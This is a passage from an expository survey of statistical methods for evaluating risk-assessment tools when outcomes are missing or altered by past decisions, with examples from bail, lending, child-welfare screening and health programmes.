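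The researchers assumed that every defendant with no recorded outcome would have failed to appear if released. In this worst case, the simulated policy still reduced missed court dates by about 14% and jailing by about 19%, which are 58.3% and 44.2% of the original reductions. Some of the gains remain because most of the benefit comes from jailing high-risk people whom judges released, and whose outcomes are therefore on file.

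The researchers also tested whether the judges' extra information helped them. They trained a model to predict each judge's decision from the recorded facts and let this "predicted judge" choose whom to jail. It matched the 9.9% reduction by raising the jailing rate 4.7 percentage points, while the real judges needed 6.6. Whatever moved judges away from their usual pattern, such as a defendant's appearance, made their decisions worse on average, though a judge may still have known something important in individual cases.

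The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This claim is more modest than the simulation's, since it could be true even if an algorithm could not replace the judges' decisions.

#### Checks on the choice of crime outcome

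Judges may care about outcomes other than missed court dates, a problem known as omitted payoffs. If they were accepting more missed dates in exchange for fewer violent crimes, the algorithm's apparent gains would not be real. But the 1% of released defendants with the highest risk of missing court were also re-arrested at a rate of 62.7%, and 4.8% were arrested for murder, rape or robbery.

| Outcome | Change if the court released people by their risk of missing court, with jailing unchanged |
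|---|---|
| Missed court dates | −24.7% |
| Any re-arrest | −11.1% |
| Re-arrest for a violent crime | −15% |
| Re-arrest for murder, rape or robbery | −13.3% |

An algorithm trained directly on murder, rape and robbery would cut re-arrests for those crimes by 57.3% and still lead to fewer missed court dates than the judges' decisions. The researchers also capped the number of Black and Hispanic defendants in jail at the judges' level, and the reduction in missed court dates hardly changed.

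These results make it unlikely that the judges were doing better on some other recorded outcome. But all the measures of reoffending are arrests, so they share any errors in the arrest records.

The team repeated the simulation on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, using data from 1990 to 2009 and counting either a missed court date or a re-arrest as failure. The gains were smaller, at 18.8% less crime or 24.5% less jailing. This dataset does not identify the judges, so the team could not compare lenient judges with strict ones, and the result depends more on the assumption about recorded facts.

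### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

Contraction can evaluate a tool only up to the release rate of the most lenient judge. Beyond that rate, the evaluator can still set limits on the number of failures. The lenient judge released 90 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them failed. If the court had released all 100, there would have been between 12 and 22 failures, because the 10 people in jail could have added anywhere from none to ten. The stricter judge, with 70 releases and 8 failures, leaves a wider range of 8 to 38. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) proves more generally that the most lenient decision-maker gives the best lower limit, provided that no other decision-maker is more likely to release any kind of person.

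*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) goes further and estimates a single value. It imagines a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. With random assignment, the failure rate among this judge's defendants would nearly equal the average risk of all defendants. No such judge exists, so the paper extrapolates the rate from real judges. In the example, 8 of the strict judge's 70 released defendants failed (11.4%), as did 12 of the lenient judge's 90 (13.3%). A straight line through these points reaches 14.3% at a release rate of 100%.

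The method needs only a few such extrapolated quantities: the average outcome and how it varies with race and with each input. The researchers can use these to fit a linear risk score for the whole population without knowing what any individual detainee would have done. They do not have to assume that judges rank detainees in the same order, or that the file records everything the judges considered.

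Arnold and colleagues used their method on New York bail cases to compare Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, meaning a missed hearing or a new arrest if released. A conventional risk score, trained on released defendants, was 2.5 percentage points higher for the Black defendants. Nearly all the usual inputs contributed. For instance, Black defendants were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction than white defendants with the same misconduct potential, so any score that counts convictions rates them as riskier. The researchers removed the part of each input that differed by race among defendants with the same misconduct potential and corrected for the missing outcomes. The gap then disappeared by construction, and the average squared error fell by 12.1%. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2020), an earlier paper by the same economists,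 found that an algorithm would recommend releasing white defendants at a rate 8 percentage points higher than Black defendants with the same misconduct potential.

The objection is that the data cannot show the shape of the line beyond the lenient judge's release rate. The 10 people whom even that judge detained may be unlike anyone the judges released. If 6 of them would have failed, the true rate is 18%, not 14.3%, but the two judges' records would be the same either way. The reduction in squared error depends on the same extrapolation, because nobody can observe the score's errors on detainees.

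How serious this is depends on how far the line must be extrapolated. In New York, the most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, so the line must extend about 17 points to reach 100%. Estimating precision requires a much longer extrapolation, because precision concerns only flagged defendants, and even lenient judges detain many of them. An evaluator should therefore report the highest release rate observed within the flagged group next to any extrapolated precision, and try a curve as well as a straight line.

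### Treating expert agreement as a label

If judges never release a certain kind of defendant, comparing judges won't help, because they all agree. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that in these cases the agreement itself is informative. They train a model to predict the human decision, which is known for every case. Where the predicted chance of a decision that lets the outcome be observed falls below some small threshold, they use the experts' implied prediction as the label. For example, a call about a child that call workers would almost always screen out gets the label "no removal from home". In the remaining cases with missing outcomes, experts sometimes do make the decision that lets the outcome be observed, so the evaluator can account for these cases by reweighting as before.

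They tried it with a threshold of 5% on records from Allegheny County's child maltreatment hotline, using the first report about each of 47,305 children. The added labels barely changed the model's measured performance. Few labels were added because workers' decisions to screen out a report were rarely predictable enough to meet the threshold.

The researchers then built a harder version from the same data, in which workers screened out every report they were not very likely to investigate, and were always right to screen it out. The model trained only on investigated cases performed as well as its competitor when tested on investigated cases. It did badly when tested with the added labels, because it had given high risk scores to reports that any worker would have dismissed.

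Experts can also agree because they share a prejudice or follow a rule that has nothing to do with risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge the possibility of shared prejudice and leave it to later work. The danger is greatest in evaluation, because a tool that repeats the experts' mistakes will score well against labels the experts supplied. Suppose the law forbids judges to release 100 of the 320 flagged defendants, and 50 of those 100 would offend. Counting all 100 as offenders raises the tool's apparent precision from 0.50 to 0.66 and its apparent sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.84.

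Evaluating a tool separately on known outcomes and on experts' estimates is safer than combining the two. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, a study of patients after cardiac arrest, scores its models in the usual way on patients whose outcome is certain. For the others, it uses experts' judgments of what would probably have happened and treats them as informed guesses. This separation lets readers see how much of a model's success depends on the guesses.

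### Using facts about the whole population

An evaluator who has outcomes for only some people may still know something about the whole population. For example, public health research often reports what share of a population has a common disease. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) uses such knowledge to estimate risk for patients whom doctors never tested.

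Their model gives each patient a risk score made up of recorded facts plus a hidden part, Z, such as how ill the patient looks. Higher risk makes a positive result more likely and also makes a test more likely. Other things, such as screening policy or access to care, can raise or lower the chance of a test at any given level of risk. The data alone do not settle this model well, since the untested patients could all be ill or all be healthy, so the researchers add two constraints:

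- The prevalence constraint fixes the average risk across tested and untested people at the known share with the disease.
- The expertise constraint says that at least one recorded fact affects testing only through risk. A patient's height, for instance, should not influence whether a doctor orders a cancer test, except in so far as it changes the risk of cancer.

In 200 simulated datasets where the researchers knew the true values, both constraints generally made the estimates more precise and more accurate. They then studied 54,746 younger women in UK Biobank, about half of whom had a mammogram in the ten years after they joined. Of those tested, 3% had a breast cancer diagnosis, while published statistics suggested a rate of 2% for the whole group. The tested women contribute 0.51 × 3% = 1.5 points of that 2%, so the rate among untested women must be about 1%. Without the constraint on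 the overall rate, the rate among untested women could take any value. The fitted model's risk scores predicted diagnoses, and its estimates of who gets tested matched known public health policy.

The method's main weakness is that its answer depends on a prevalence figure and modeling assumptions that the evaluator brings from outside the data. If the true rate for these women were 2.5%, the untested would have a rate of about 2%, twice as high. UK Biobank's participants are volunteers, so a national figure may not fit them. The prevalence constraint also fixes only the average. Which untested women have the higher risk depends on the model's assumptions that the hidden part of the risk adds to the recorded part and follows a particular distribution. An evaluator could vary both the prevalence and the distribution and report which of the tool's figures change.

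The expertise constraint requires a separate justification for each fact it is applied to. Balachandar and colleagues did not apply it to race, income, genetics or age, because any of these might affect who gets a mammogram regardless of risk. In court, the constraint would probably suit even fewer facts, since a judge may respond to almost anything in the file.

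## Bounding performance when past decisions used hidden information

When hidden information makes reweighting unreliable, an evaluator can assume a limit on how much that information mattered and report all the performance figures consistent with that limit. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) develops this idea into a general method for missing outcomes, similar to the use of the hidden share for mislabelled ones.

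### The unknown difference in risk

Take a group of loan applicants with the same recorded facts. The bank approved a share p of them, and a share r of those it approved defaulted. Let δ be the default rate that the refused applicants would have had, minus r. The default risk of the whole group is then

r + (1 − p) × δ

Suppose the bank approved 60% of the group and 20% of those defaulted, so the risk is 0.20 + 0.40 × δ. If the bank's decisions depended only on recorded facts, δ is 0 and the risk is 20%, the same figure that reweighting gives. If refused applicants would default at one to two times the rate of approved ones, δ is between 0 and 0.20 and the risk is between 20% and 28%. With no assumption, the default rate among refused applicants could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so δ is between −0.20 and 0.80 and the risk is between 12% and 52%. The worst-case check in the New York bail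 study, which counted every detained defendant as a failure, corresponds to the top of this last range.

If the bank refused every applicant of a certain kind, there is no observed rate to start from, so the range is 0% to 100%.

Many older methods instead limit how strongly hidden information affected the decision. Rambachan and colleagues think this is hard to judge when people made the decisions, especially for loans, which depend on both the bank's offer and the applicant's acceptance. But one limit can be converted into the other. If the refused applicants would default at 40%, then 28 in 100 applicants would default, and the bank approved 12 of those 28, or 43%, compared with 67% of everyone else. An evaluator who cannot say whether "twice the rate" is reasonable can ask whether the bank's staff were that good at spotting defaulters.

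### Three ways to justify a limit

The simplest limit is a multiple of the observed rate, as in the example. It allows a larger increase for applicants with higher observed rates, since doubling a rate of 2% adds 2 points and doubling a rate of 20% adds 20. A tighter limit is easier to defend when the file is detailed, because less then depends on hidden information. As with the hidden share, a limit that is too tight will exclude the truth. In the earlier bail example with confounding, the detained defendants in the flagged group would have offended at three times the rate of the released ones. An evaluator who allowed for at most twice the rate would report sensitivity between 0.67 and 0.75 and precision between 0.25 and 0.38, when the true figures are 0.80 and 0.50.

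An evaluator can also use a second outcome that the records show for everyone. For example, a lender may be able to see whether the people it refused later defaulted on a credit card. The evaluator must assume that the two outcomes agree equally often for refused and approved applicants with the same recorded facts. Suppose card and loan outcomes agree for 90% of the approved applicants, and 15% of the refused ones defaulted on a card. The 10% of refused applicants whose outcomes disagree could all have defaulted on the card but would have repaid the loan, so 5% of refused applicants would have defaulted on the loan. Or they could all have kept up their card payments but would have defaulted on the loan, which raises that share to 25%. The risk for the whole group is then between 14% and 22%.

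Hidden information can undermine this assumption too. If the bank refused people who had just lost their jobs, many of them might manage a small card payment but fail to repay a large loan. If card and loan outcomes matched for 80% of the refused applicants, up to 35% of them could default on the loan. Applicants without a card have no second outcome.

The remaining justification is random assignment of cases to decision-makers, which the previous section used to compare judges. Suppose two loan officers each receive 100 applicants from the same group.

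| | Approved | Defaulted | Possible risk for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient officer | 80 | 18 | 18% to 38% |
| Strict officer | 40 | 6 | 6% to 66% |
| Both together, ignoring who decided | 120 of 200 | 24 | 12% to 52% |

Because chance decided which officer saw each applicant, the true risk must lie in both officers' ranges, so it is between 18% and 38%. The evaluator repeats the calculation for each kind of applicant and takes the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. With real data, Rambachan and colleagues use smooth approximations of this maximum and minimum, because the usual statistical corrections fail on the exact versions. The approximations can make the range too narrow. With 20 officers and a smoothing setting of 100, each end could move inward by up to 3 percentage points, so the evaluator should check that a higher setting gives similar results.

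An evaluator can also combine several justifications. If their ranges do not overlap, at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

### Bounds on sensitivity and on squared error

The bounds on risk also bound the tool's performance, but the calculation depends on the performance measure. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the tool flags 400 of them, and the bank approves 60% of the flagged applicants and 60% of the unflagged ones.

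| | Approved | Of whom defaulted | Refused | Of whom would default, at one to two times the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 72 | 160 | 48 to 96 |
| Not flagged | 360 | 48 | 240 | 32 to 64 |

The tool gives flagged applicants a score of 0.30 and the others 0.13, the default rates among approved applicants in each group. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for default and 0 for repayment.

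| Default rate among refused applicants | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as among approved applicants | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.153 |
| Double in both groups | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.196 |
| Double among flagged applicants only | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.173 |
| Double among unflagged applicants only | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.177 |

The first two rows give the bounds on squared error, and the last two give the bounds on sensitivity and the false positive rate. Each person adds to the squared error separately, so the evaluator can find the worst case for each kind of applicant and add up the results. For someone with score s, a default instead of a repayment changes the squared error by 1 − 2s, so it raises the error if s is below 0.5 and lowers it if s is above 0.5. The evaluator can bound precision the same way because the number of flagged people is known.

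Sensitivity is the share of defaulters the tool flags, and the total number of defaulters is also unknown. One more hidden defaulter raises sensitivity if the tool flagged that person and lowers it if the tool did not. Sensitivity is therefore highest when the number of defaulters is at its upper limit among flagged applicants and at its lower limit among the rest. The false positive rate behaves similarly. When scores take many values, the evaluator has to search over all applicants together, which Rambachan and colleagues do by turning the ratio into a linear program, a standard optimisation problem.

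They also estimate the limits with a version of the doubly robust method. In simulations with 1,000 people each, the estimated limits on sensitivity averaged 0.504 and 0.544, within 0.004 of the true ones. They derive confidence intervals for squared error. For sensitivity, they prove only that the estimates approach the true limits as the sample grows, so an evaluator with a small sample has less protection against chance.

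### Personal loans at an Australian bank

Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to 372,346 applications for personal loans at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. The median loan was for AU$10,000 and the median interest rate offered was 14.9%. About a third of the applications became loans, which required both the bank's approval and the applicant's acceptance. Of those loans, 2.0% defaulted within five months. The bank recorded income, occupation and credit history, but it might not know other things, such as whether the applicant had a better offer from another lender.

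The researchers first compared two risk scores. The ordinary score predicts default as if applicants without a loan were like those with one. The cautious score is the upper limit on each applicant's risk, assuming that applicants without a loan would default at up to twice the rate of similar applicants with one. The scores rank people differently because the upper limit rises most for the kinds of applicants who seldom got loans. Suppose two applicants both have an ordinary score of 4%, but 90% of people like the first got a loan and only 20% of people like the second did. Their upper limits would be 4.4% and 7.2%.

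Among applicants whom the ordinary score placed in the fifth of ten risk bands, 18.7% moved to the three lowest or three highest bands. If the bank lent only to the safest third, switching scores would change the decision on 10.1% of all applications. The cautious score also penalizes people for belonging to groups the bank rarely served, whether or not they are riskier, and these figures do not measure that drawback.

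The researchers then evaluated a benchmark score that they had trained only on loans the bank had made.

| Assumed default rate without a loan, compared with similar applicants who got one | Mean squared error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.143 | 0.637 |
| Up to 1.5 times | – | 0.575 to 0.705 |
| Up to 2 times | 0.138 to 0.182 | – |

They also split the applicants at the median income. If hidden information played no part, the squared error was 0.169 for the lower-income half, 24% higher than the 0.136 for the higher-income half. The ranges of possible error for the two halves first meet when applicants without a loan may default at up to 1.69 times the rate of similar applicants with one. At any smaller multiple, the error must be larger for lower-income applicants. By AUC, the score did slightly better for lower-income applicants, 0.616 against 0.603, and the two AUC ranges already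 overlapped almost completely at a multiple of 1.25.

The gap could vanish at a multiple of 1.69, but only if hidden information worked in opposite directions for the lower- and higher-income halves, so the finding seems more robust than the number suggests. However, the researchers also assumed that applicants without a loan are never safer than similar applicants with one. People who turned the bank down for a cheaper loan elsewhere may well be safer. Allowing for them would lower the smallest possible error for the lower-income half, so the gap could vanish at a multiple below 1.69.

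The squared errors are also surprisingly large. With a default rate of 2.0%, scoring every borrower zero would give a squared error of only 0.02. The benchmark scores must therefore be far too high for many people, and the income gap may reflect the scale of the scores more than their ability to separate borrowers who default from those who repay. The AUC results also suggest this.

### Reject inference and its critics

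Lenders faced this problem long before computer scientists named it selective labels. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* describes two traditions in credit scoring. In the "known good-bad" approach, lenders build and test a score on approved applicants alone. In reject inference, they fill in the missing outcomes of refused applicants, for example by extrapolating from approved ones, and then treat the filled-in values as data. Some lenders raise the observed default rate by a rule of thumb.

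Rambachan and colleagues cite a 1993 paper by Hand and Henley whose title, *Can reject inference ever work?*, raises the main doubt. In the method above, extrapolation sets δ to 0, and a rule of thumb sets it to some other single value. Neither adds evidence about the refused applicants. Training a model on its own extrapolations therefore gives it no new information, and a test that uses them as labels gives the model a better score for matching its own predictions.

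Trying several rules of thumb does not reveal the uncertainty either. In the example of 1,000 applicants, sensitivity is 0.60 whether refused applicants default at the same rate as approved ones or at twice that rate, so an analyst who applied the same multiple to everyone would conclude that hidden information hardly matters. But the multiple may differ between flagged and unflagged applicants, so sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.68.

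A lender must approve or refuse every application, even when it knows the risk only as a range. Rambachan and colleagues propose a decision rule that gives the best result in the worst case. Suppose a default costs three times what a repaid loan earns, so the lender breaks even at a risk of 25%. For the group whose risk lies between 20% and 28%, the ordinary estimate of 20% favours lending. If the lender counts only gains and losses on its loans, the worst case is a risk of 28%, and the rule is to refuse. But if it also counts refusing a good borrower as a loss equal to the earnings on a repaid loan, refusal could lose up to 0.80 times those earnings per applicant, against 0.12 for lending, and the rule favours approval. A regulator should therefore ask a lender which harms its "cautious" policy takes into account.

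### The trade-off between fairness and accuracy

Performance ranges for individual tools can make it hard to tell whether a better tool exists. Under US employment law, a selection procedure with a disparate impact can be unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact, so an auditor may have to compare the tool in use with every possible replacement. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* searches for the smallest disparity among models about as accurate as the one in use. Its audit of COMPAS found that the tool produced larger disparities between Black and white defendants than any model in that set. When outcomes are missing, however, its method requires past decisions to have depended only on recorded facts.

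*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, an October 2026 draft, drops that requirement. It measures accuracy by the tool's error rate in each of two groups, and fairness by the difference in the share of each group that the tool flags. A tool is on the frontier if no other tool is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. The flagged shares do not depend on outcomes, so hidden information affects only the error rates.

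Comparing two tools under the same missing outcomes can show that one makes fewer errors even when their separate error ranges overlap. Suppose an existing tool and an alternative disagree about 100 of 1,000 people in one group. Among those 100, the alternative is right about 55, the existing tool is right about 15, and 30 have no recorded outcome. Of the 900 people on whom the tools agree, both are wrong about 100, and another 270 have no recorded outcome. Bounded separately, the existing tool makes 155 to 455 errors and the alternative makes 115 to 415. But the 270 people add the same number of errors to both tools. Even if the existing tool is right about all 30 disputed people without outcomes, the alternative makes 10 fewer errors.

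The draft proves that this worst case, in which every missing outcome matches the existing tool's prediction, is the only one an auditor needs to check. If the existing tool is off the frontier in that case, a single alternative reduces the error rate in both groups without widening the fairness gap, whatever the missing outcomes are. The draft also shows how to construct the alternative with the largest guaranteed reduction. This comparison can succeed without a limit on hidden information, whereas Rambachan and colleagues need one to get a narrow range for a single tool.

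The proof covers only yes-or-no outcomes and these particular measures, and it requires some recorded events and non-events among every kind of person. The paper does not yet apply the method to real data, and its statistical test for a better alternative still assumes that decisions depended only on recorded facts. An existing tool passes the worst-case check if some set of missing outcomes would put it on the frontier, so passing does not show that the tool is actually there.

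The check is also easy to pass when many outcomes are missing. An alternative is certain to improve accuracy only if it is right, counting only recorded outcomes, about more than half of all the people on whom the two tools disagree. At the Australian bank, only about a third of applicants had a recorded outcome. Unless the disputed applicants got loans much more often than the rest, no alternative could meet that standard at the bank without some limit on hidden information.

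## Outcomes that the decision itself changes

A refused loan applicant leaves no repayment record. Records do exist for a student who gets a tutor, a family that a county investigates, or a patient who joins a care programme, but they show what happened after the intervention. If the intervention helped, these people look as though they had never been at much risk, even if every label is accurate.

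### How help hides the risk that prompted it

Suppose 1,000 students have the same marks and attendance, and 60% would fail the final exam without a tutor, while 20% would fail with one. Teachers find tutors for 800 of them. Of those 800, 160 fail, as do 120 of the other 200, so the school records 280 failures, a rate of 28%.

If a tool correctly predicts the 60% risk without a tutor, its prediction will look more than twice as high as it should be in a held-out test. A tool trained on the file will predict 28% and look perfectly calibrated, although no student in the group faces a 28% risk with or without a tutor.

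The file can also rank groups in the wrong order. Suppose another 1,000 students have a 40% risk of failing and have never had tutors. They look riskier than the first group, whose recorded failure rate is 28%. If the school moves its 800 tutors to them, failures in the first group rise from 280 to 600. Even if tutoring also cuts the risk to 20% for tutored students in the second group, total failures rise from 680 to 840.

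### Testing against the outcome without help

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, propose testing risk assessment tools against the outcome under one stated decision, usually to do nothing. Counterfactual evaluation redefines the usual measures in terms of Y⁰, the outcome for a person who gets no help. Sensitivity, for example, becomes the share flagged among people who would have the event without help.

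In the next example, a tool flags 400 of 1,000 students. Without tutors, 240 of the flagged students and 60 of the others would fail. Teachers tutor 320 of the flagged students, chosen at random, and none of the others. A tutor again cuts a flagged student's risk of failing from 60% to 20%.

| Outcomes used in the test | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would happen without tutors (the truth) | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
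| Recorded outcomes of all students | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Recorded outcomes of untutored students only | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Untutored students, reweighted to represent everyone | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

Testing the tool on all students counts every tutoring success as a mistake. Testing on untutored students avoids this, but only 80 of those 680 students are flagged, so flagged students make up 12% of the test instead of 40%. Reweighting, as for the released defendants, restores the right proportions.

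Coston and colleagues use the doubly robust version. They compute a stand-in for Y⁰ for every person:

φ = μ₀(X) + (1 − D) × (Y − μ₀(X)) / (1 − π(X))

Here D is 1 for people who got help, π(X) is the chance that someone with characteristics X got it, and μ₀(X) is the estimated risk without it. Sensitivity is the sum of φ over flagged people divided by the sum over everyone, and precision is the average φ among flagged people. The false positive rate has the same formula as sensitivity, with 1 − φ in place of φ. Only totals and averages of φ are meaningful, because a single φ can fall below 0 or above 1. For example, a flagged student with μ₀(X) = 0.60 and π(X) = 0.80 gets 0.60 + 0.40/0.20 = 2.6 after failing without a tutor and −2.4 after passing without one.

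Like reweighting, the method assumes that past decisions depended only on recorded facts and that every kind of person sometimes went without help. Coston and colleagues suggest dropping the people who are nearly certain to get help, since nobody needs a score to decide about them. The method also assumes that helping one person does not change another person's outcome, which would be false if tutored students taught their friends what they learned.

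Counterfactual evaluation of this kind suits a service that has to reach the people at greatest risk. A service that aims to prevent as many events as possible needs to find the people it would help most. If a tutor lowers one group of students' risk from 90% to 85% and another's from 60% to 20%, the second group benefits far more, even though the first is at greater risk. Coston and colleagues note that their method can be adapted to the goal of preventing the most events, with different performance measures.

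### The Allegheny test

Coston and colleagues first tried their method on 100,000 simulated people, for whom they knew the outcome both with and without help. Help reduced each person's risk by 90%. The event rate was 17% in the simulated records and would have been 40% if no one had been helped. They trained one model on all the records and another on only the people who weren't helped, then tested both in several ways. The model trained on all the records did better when tested on the recorded outcomes, but the other did better when tested on the true outcomes without help. Of the methods they tried, the doubly robust estimates came closest to the results based on those true outcomes.

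They then used more than 30,000 calls to Allegheny County's child maltreatment hotline, with over 1,000 facts about each. The baseline decision was to screen a call out, meaning not to investigate it, and the outcome was a new report within six months. They could not use removal from home, which the county's own tool predicts, because the county removes a child only after an investigation, so its records cannot be used to estimate the risk of removal without an investigation.

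The ranking of the two models again depended on the test. The model trained on all calls looked better on recorded outcomes, and the two looked equally good on screened-out calls. On the doubly robust test, the model trained on screened-out calls performed better, and the model trained on all calls underestimated risk.

Nobody knows the true Y⁰ for real calls, so the researchers compared the models' scores with social workers' decisions. Social workers decide whether to investigate, then whether to offer services, then whether to remove the child. If they judge risk competently, the children they remove should have the highest scores and the screened-out children the lowest. The model trained on screened-out calls produced this order, but the model trained on all calls gave more high scores to screened-out children than to any other group.

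At the county's screening rate of about half of all calls, the model trained on all calls would have screened out nearly 50% of the cases that ended in removal, while the other model would have screened in 73% of them. Their AUCs for predicting removal were 0.48 and 0.62, so the model trained on all calls did slightly worse than random guessing.

This is good evidence that the help had distorted the training data, but weaker evidence that the better model measures danger to children, because the check relies on the same agency's judgement. The condition about recorded facts is more plausible here than in a courtroom, since the data include the allegation and the workers' ratings of risk and danger.

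### Fairness gaps that help creates

If one group gets more help than another, a tool can look unfair when it isn't. Coston and colleagues give the example of tutoring sessions that clash with girls' sports practice, so that only boys can attend. Suppose 30 of 100 boys and 30 of 100 girls would fail without a tutor, a tool flags exactly those 60 students, and tutoring enables 20 of the flagged boys to pass. In the school's records, 20 of the 90 boys who passed had been flagged, a false positive rate of 0.22. The rate for girls is 0. An auditor would conclude that the tool is biased against boys, although it correctly predicted which students in both groups would fail without a tutor.

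In the Allegheny data, the county was more likely to investigate calls about Black families, and investigation lowers the chance of a new report. The model trained on screened-out calls therefore seemed poorly calibrated by race when tested on recorded outcomes, but it was well calibrated for both Black and white children in the doubly robust test.

Two groups with equal recorded event rates may not have equal rates if no one is helped. Coston and colleagues prove that both can be equal only if group differences in who gets help and in how well it works cancel out, which there is no reason to expect. In their experiments, standard methods for equalising measures based on recorded outcomes sometimes widened the gap between groups in the counterfactual measures.

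### When label errors depend on the decision

Counterfactual evaluation does not correct measurement error in the proxy. For example, a new report to a hotline is a poor measure of harm whether or not there is an investigation. Help can also change how often the label is wrong, because people who get help often have more contact with the staff who keep the records.

Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, deal with both problems together. They give each decision its own pair of label error rates. For people who received decision d,

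recorded risk = (1 − b_d) × true risk + a_d × (1 − true risk)

where a_d is the rate of false records under that decision and b_d the rate of missed events. Their illustration is a patient who, left out of a care programme, has a heart attack that nobody diagnoses. Inside the programme, the same patient would have had no heart attack, but a doctor would have recorded one by mistake.

A hypothetical care programme shows why both corrections are necessary. Of 1,000 patients, 60% would have a serious episode of illness without the programme and 20% would have one with it. The programme enrols 800. Nurses see enrolled patients more often, so the records include 90% of their episodes, compared with 70% for the other patients. The records contain no false entries. They therefore show 144 episodes among enrolled patients and 84 among the rest.

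| Correction | Estimated risk without the programme |
|---|---|
| None (228 of 1,000) | 23% |
| Missed episodes only | 28% |
| Effect of the programme only (84 of 200) | 42% |
| Both (42% ÷ 0.70) | 60% |

#### The health-cost label, by enrolment

Guerdan and colleagues re-examined the hospital data in which medical cost stood in for medical need, using the synthetic version that Obermeyer and colleagues released. They counted patients above the 55th percentile of cost as having the proxy event, and patients above the 55th percentile of chronic conditions as having the target event. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolment at the 55th percentile.

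| Patients | Number | False positive rate of the cost label | False negative rate of the cost label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48,784 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Not enrolled | 48,332 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Enrolled | 452 | 0.64 | 0.13 |

The error rates for all patients are nearly useless for the enrolled ones. Even if no enrolled patient were in high need, 64% of them would still have high costs. With the overall error rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula would then give an estimate of (0.64 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37 − 0.38), or 108%, in high need.

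Guerdan and colleagues say that the difference is consistent with closer medical supervision, which raises costs at any given level of illness. But the hospital found candidates by predicted cost, so many enrolled patients would probably have had high costs without the programme too, and the table cannot separate the two explanations. The researchers checked that the difference was not an accident of the synthetic data by applying the same process again to the released records, which gave rates of 0.65 and 0.14 for the enrolled patients.

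The re-analysis does not undermine the original finding of racial bias, because fewer than 1% of patients were enrolled in the programme and Obermeyer and colleagues found no sign that it affected Black and White patients differently.

#### The weighted corrected loss

To train a model for the risk under decision d, Guerdan and colleagues take only the people who received d and apply the corrected loss described earlier, with that decision's own a_d and b_d. They then weight each person by

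w(X) = P(D = d) / P(D = d | X)

This is the usual reweighting, scaled so that the weights average 1. On average, the weighted loss equals the ordinary loss the model would have on the true outcomes if everyone received decision d.

That result requires the same causal conditions as counterfactual evaluation. It also requires error rates to be the same for everyone with the same decision and the same true outcome. Guerdan and colleagues concede that this is doubtful for the cost label, where the errors differ by race, and suggest combining their method with one that allows error rates to differ between groups.

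If the error rates are unknown, the evaluator can estimate them from anchor cases or a known average risk, as before, but separately for each decision.

#### What happens when only one fault is corrected

Guerdan and colleagues began with simulated data, where they knew each person's true outcome under both decisions. They added label errors to the records of people who received no help and trained several models on 60,000 records. The table shows how accurately, in per cent, each model predicted the true outcome a person would have without help.

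| What the model corrects | 40% of events missed | 20% of events missed, 20% of non-events falsely recorded | 40% of non-events falsely recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fault | 54 | 55 | 47 |
| Label error only | 62 | 60 | 61 |
| Effect of the decision only | 51 | 75 | 62 |
| Both, with known error rates | 74 | 73 | 75 |
| Both, with estimated error rates | 69 | 67 | 65 |
| No correction needed (trained on the truth) | 77 | 77 | 77 |

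Correcting only for the decision's effect on outcomes works when the label misses events and records false ones at equal rates, because these errors move every predicted risk towards 50% but never past it. When the label misses 40% of events and records no false ones, the same correction does worse than no correction.

The researchers also used two real trials that assigned help at random. In Oregon, a 2008 lottery gave people the chance to enrol in public health insurance, and the outcome was a new chronic diagnosis within a year. The other trial offered job training to people on low incomes, and the outcome was unemployment. The researchers flipped some of the labels of people without the intervention. They also made the training data less random, for example by removing better-off lottery winners, and tested the models on untouched trial data. Since nobody can observe the same person's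 outcome both with and without the programme, they compared each model's estimate of the programme's average effect with the effect found in the trial.

Models that ignored the decision estimated effects near zero. In Oregon they appeared accurate only because the true effect was small, at 1.5 percentage points. They did badly in the job-training trial, where the programme cut unemployment by 7.7 points. The model that corrected only for the decision was highly sensitive to the label errors. For example, if 30% of untrained people and 22% of trained people are out of work, but the records miss 40% of the unemployment among the untrained, their rate appears to be 18% and the training seems to cause unemployment. The model that corrected for both the decision and the label errors, using the right error rates, did about as well as one trained on unaltered labels.

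Estimated error rates were less reliable. A common anchor assumes that someone in the data is certain to have the event. In Oregon, a model trained on the unaltered labels gave no one a risk above about 0.85 without the insurance offer, so this anchor would imply that a perfect label misses 15% of events. Anchoring on the lowest risk and the known average risk worked well. The weights made no difference in the real trials, perhaps because the models were flexible enough to learn the right pattern without them.

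### When the decision removes the outcome

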